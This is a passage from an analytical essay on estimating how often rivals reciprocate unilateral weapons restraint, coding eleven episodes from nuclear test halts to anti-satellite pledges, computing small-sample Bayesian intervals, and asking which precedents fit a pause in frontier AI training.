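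Someone studying restraint could take those 24 types of weapon and a fixed set of rival pairs, then search official announcements for the start of any halt. They could use treaties as a check, as Vaynman and Volpe did. This method would miss weapons that a government abandoned in secret, but those cases are evidence only about whether states can hold back. If the search found more cases than the researcher had time to study, they should follow Geddes's advice and choose among them at random.

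Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include a negative case only if the outcome they are studying could have happened. A country with no anti-satellite missiles can't reciprocate a promise not to test them, so its non-response doesn't belong in the count.

Coders should then record the circumstances of each halt using only documents written before the rival responded. Otherwise, a coder who knows that the rival ignored a halt will be tempted to judge the halt half-hearted.

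| Circumstance | What the coder has to establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What the sender would have done without the halt | Cheap restraint persuades little |
| Visibility | Whether the rival could see the halt and check it | Nixon's biological laboratories gave off no signal |
| Conditions | What the sender asked for, and by when | Carter named neither an amount nor a date |
| Reversibility | How long the sender would need to resume | The United States needed nearly eight months in 1961–62 |
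| Relative strength | Who was ahead | A leader's halt may look like an attempt to freeze its lead |
| Prior hostility | How the two sides had treated each other beforehand | It affects both the choice to hold back and the response |

The size of the sacrifice is the hardest of these to establish because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. For treaties, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend of the preceding years as a rough baseline. A government that has been carrying out ten tests a year gives up more by stopping than one that has just finished a test series and dismissed its crews.

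Coders should record separately whether the rival believed the restraint was real, whether it reciprocated, whether it exploited the restraint, and how long the restraint lasted. A single label of success or failure would hide combinations that matter. For example, if Moscow believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and built its own anyway, the renunciation was credible but didn't persuade Moscow to reciprocate. Coders should take evidence of belief from private records wherever possible, and write "unknown" when they have only public statements.

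Researchers should measure outcomes the same number of years after every halt. Geddes shows how an end date can mislead, using the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. Hirschman argued that competing groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after two years in which inflation had fallen from 33 percent to 10 or less. It soon climbed again, and the country had hyperinflation in the 1970s. Hirschman could not have known this, but part of his argument rested on those two unusual years. A fixed interval doesn't guarantee that the last year will be typical, but it does stop researchers from picking a convenient one.

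At least two people should code each case independently and publish their disagreements, which can be very large. According to Fearon, Huth and Russett found that threats had stopped an attack in 34 of 58 crises, while Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 of those crises as genuine tests and at most two as successes. Both pairs used the same definition, but Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour such as troop movements, and Lebow and Stein wanted stronger evidence of what leaders intended. Fearon thinks the theory both pairs used was too vague to settle the matter. He also argues that by discarding the less believable threats, Lebow and Stein kept the crises in which threats were most likely to fail.

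Finally, episodes can be linked. The Soviet test halt of March 1958 helped produce the Western offer that August, so a researcher could reasonably count them as one episode or two. Treating linked episodes as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence. The simplest remedy is to record the links and calculate the rate both ways.

### Eleven episodes, coded

The table below applies the codes to eleven episodes from the Cold War onward in which a rival could have reciprocated. It leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention, which was a binding treaty from the start, and Anthropic's training delay, which is too recent. The result is only an illustration, because the cases don't come from a sampling frame and a single coder assigned the codes from secondary accounts and a limited set of documents.

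| Restraint and sender | Cost to sender | Read as sincere? | Reciprocated within two years? | Exploited? | Sender still holding back after five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 (United States and Britain) | Moderate | Unknown | Yes | Partly | No |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 (United States) | Low | Unknown | Yes | No sign | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1969 (United States) | Low | Unknown | No | Unclear | Yes |
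| Chemical weapons production, 1969 (United States) | Moderate | Unknown | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Neutron bomb, 1978 (United States) | Low | Unknown | Promise only | No sign | No |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 (Soviet Union) | Moderate | No | No | No sign | No |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 (United States) | Moderate | Mostly | Yes | No sign | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, 1991 (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Low | Unknown | Yes | No sign | Yes |
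| Nuclear tests, 1998 (India and Pakistan) | Unclear | Unknown | Yes | No sign | Yes |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 2019 (Russia) | Doubtful | Probably not | No | No sign | Yes |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 (United States) | Low | Unknown | No | No sign | Too early |

Many of these entries are debatable. The Soviet Union had agreed to new test ban talks before Kennedy announced his halt in 1963, so its later conduct may not have been a response to him. India and Pakistan separately stopped testing in the same year, so either could be the sender. A fixed five-year mark also produces some odd results, because a halt can pass it and still end later. Russia's missile moratorium ended in its seventh year, and the United States reversed its halt in chemical weapons production after 18 years.

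To turn the entries into a rate, one needs a method that works for very small samples. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error performs badly on them, according to Brown, Cai and DasGupta, who recommend several replacements. One of them treats the unknown rate as something to be estimated by Bayes' rule. It starts from a neutral belief, which statisticians write as a Beta(½, ½) distribution. After $x$ successes in $n$ cases, the belief becomes

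$$\text{Beta}\!\left(x+\tfrac12,\; n-x+\tfrac12\right)$$

and the middle 95 percent of that distribution is the interval. The next table gives it for three defensible ways of counting reciprocation.

| Way of counting | Reciprocated | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous: every row counts, and a matching promise is enough | 6 of 11 | 55% | 27–80% |
| Middle: the two halts of 1969 count as one, as do the two of 1991, and a promise is not enough | 4 of 9 | 44% | 17–75% |
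| Strict: as in the middle version, but both sides must still be holding back after five years | 3 of 8 | 38% | 12–70% |

The strict count omits the anti-satellite pledge, which has not yet lasted five years. If the Soviet response of 1963 is also no longer counted as a success, the figure falls to 2 of 8, with an interval from 6 to 59 percent. Using the same eleven episodes, an advocate could truthfully say that rivals reciprocated more than half the time, and a sceptic that they did so a quarter of the time.

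The intervals are too narrow. They assume that the cases are independent and share an underlying rate, but eight of the eleven rows involve the same two governments. They also ignore how the cases became known. If successes were twice as likely as failures to reach the list, the middle estimate should drop from 44 to 29 percent, and if failures were twice as likely, it should rise to 62 percent. Both biases are plausible. The 1991 exchange is well known because it went well, and the neutron bomb is remembered largely because it went badly.

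Increasing the sample to 30 independent cases would still leave a wide interval, from 24 to 58 percent with 12 responses.

The column on sincerity has the weakest evidence. One rival mostly believed the sender, two apparently did not, and the evidence for the other eight is missing or consists of public statements. Rivals could therefore have read the restraint as sincere in anywhere from 1 to 9 of the 11 cases. More archival work on these cases would help answer this question more than adding new ones.

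Durability looks better. Seven of the ten senders with a full five years of follow-up were still holding back, which gives an interval from 39 to 91 percent. Three of those seven did so without any response from the rival. That is what one would expect if most of them had given up something they didn't much want, and the cost column, which has no high entries, supports this reading. The episodes therefore give no direct evidence about a leading state that gives up the technology it values most, which is how many people in Washington would see a pause in AI.

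### Which cases resemble AI

Estimating a base rate for AI requires deciding which past cases to count, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, and each can have its own rate. Six of the eleven episodes were halts to testing, and rivals reciprocated in four of them. The other five concerned production or deployment, and rivals clearly reciprocated in only one. A pause in training large AI models resembles a test ban because it stops a few large and expensive events. It also resembles a halt in production because a rival can't easily tell what a data centre is doing. The first comparison gives a starting estimate of 67 percent for reciprocation, and the second gives 20 percent.

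The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they still have to decide which facts their belief should depend on. He holds that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so it makes little sense to ask how likely a rival is to reciprocate without specifying the circumstances. An estimate for AI should therefore state its conditions, for example that the leading state has made a sacrifice by halting and that its rival can only partly verify the halt.

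A dispute over autonomous weapons shows how people choose a reference class badly. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offers the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The laser ban is attractive as a model because governments agreed to it before anyone had used blinding lasers in war. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and notes that no signatory had violated it.

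Crootof combined her own study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts to identify twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective or easy to replace, that armed forces have not yet adopted it, and that others can detect its use. Most of the factors favoured the laser ban. Armies could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily, and even ones that blind people by accident, so they gave up very little. For autonomous weapons, pressure from campaigners was the only factor that clearly pointed towards success. She concluded that such weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which governments tried and failed to ban.

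This is a better way to choose precedents than starting from the most encouraging one, but the factors need the kind of test that Geddes gave Skocpol. Crootof describes her part of the list as characteristics common to successful bans, but some may be just as common among failed ones. Comparing autonomous weapons with crossbows and submarines is a partial test. Her factors also predict whether a ban will hold, not whether a rival will believe the sender.

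Most of Crootof's factors would also be discouraging for a slowdown in frontier AI. The technology is useful, new, disruptive and already used by militaries, and violations would be hard to identify. Public concern is again an encouraging factor.

Vaynman and Volpe use two features instead of twelve: how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on it. Their worst combination is a technology that is used everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, because inspectors would have to look closely and would see many unrelated secrets. They would put semiconductors and high-performance computers in this category, but their frame excludes both because neither is a weapon. They warn that adding them would make the theory look stronger than it is, because states had never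 seriously tried to limit those technologies, so the absence of agreements didn't show that inspection was the obstacle.

An article in War on the Rocks applies the same two features to the computing clusters that train frontier models, and places them between the easy and hard cases. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is at least a physical object. Biotechnology is a harder case because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. By this measure, the Biological Weapons Convention is too pessimistic a precedent for limits on large clusters. It may be a fair precedent for AI that runs on modest hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* likens the convention's verification problems to those of military AI.

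A researcher could use these features to weight the historical cases, giving more weight to episodes in which the sacrifice was large, checking was partial and relations were poor, and setting the weights before looking at the outcomes. Of the eleven cases, the American halt in chemical weapons production in 1969 and Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 probably fit best, and neither led to a matching halt within two years. But two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and joint restraint by a few companies would need a different reference class, closer to the biologists at Asilomar.

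### If AI is unlike anything before it

Some people will object that AI is too different from any earlier technology for a base rate to be informative. Nuclear powers knew what a bomb would do, but Hatz notes that people disagree about how dangerous AI is and that its development is fast and hard to predict.

The differences matter less for some questions than for others. How a government judges a rival's motives depends partly on its own institutions and on the history between the two countries, which don't change with the technology. Its ability to check what the rival is doing depends heavily on the technology, so evidence on this from nuclear testing transfers badly to AI. Hatz adds that a precedent can sometimes be useful without closely resembling AI. Examining the differences can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

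The calculation can also account for doubt about how closely the historical cases resemble AI. Someone who thinks each case is half as informative about AI as it would be about another nuclear halt can count the 4 responses in 9 cases as 2 in 4½. This widens the interval from 17–75 percent to 11–83 percent. Someone who thinks the cases are uninformative about AI is left with the neutral starting belief, whose 95 percent interval runs from below 1 percent to above 99 percent.

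Rejecting every precedent is consistent, but it doesn't support the conclusion that people often draw from it. It leaves no historical grounds for Bessent's certainty that "the Chinese won't pause", or for saying that restraint will work. Either claim would need other evidence, such as what Chinese officials say in private or what China's companies stand to gain. Any reliable evidence of this kind should outweigh a base rate this vague anyway.

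The objection is strongest where there are no recorded cases. Without a case in which restraint required a large sacrifice, any estimate for a long AI pause extrapolates beyond the data, and weighting the cases differently can't fix that. Researchers may find some of the missing cases in archives, but others may not exist, because governments have so seldom given up something they badly wanted.

For AI, researchers could avoid much of the selection bias by listing cases before anyone knows how they end. They would record each announced halt or delay when it happens, along with its cost, its conditions, the rivals who might respond, and a date for checking what they did. Anthropic's training delay of 30 November 2026 could be listed now, with a check due in November 2028, and it would stay on the list even if people had forgotten it by then.
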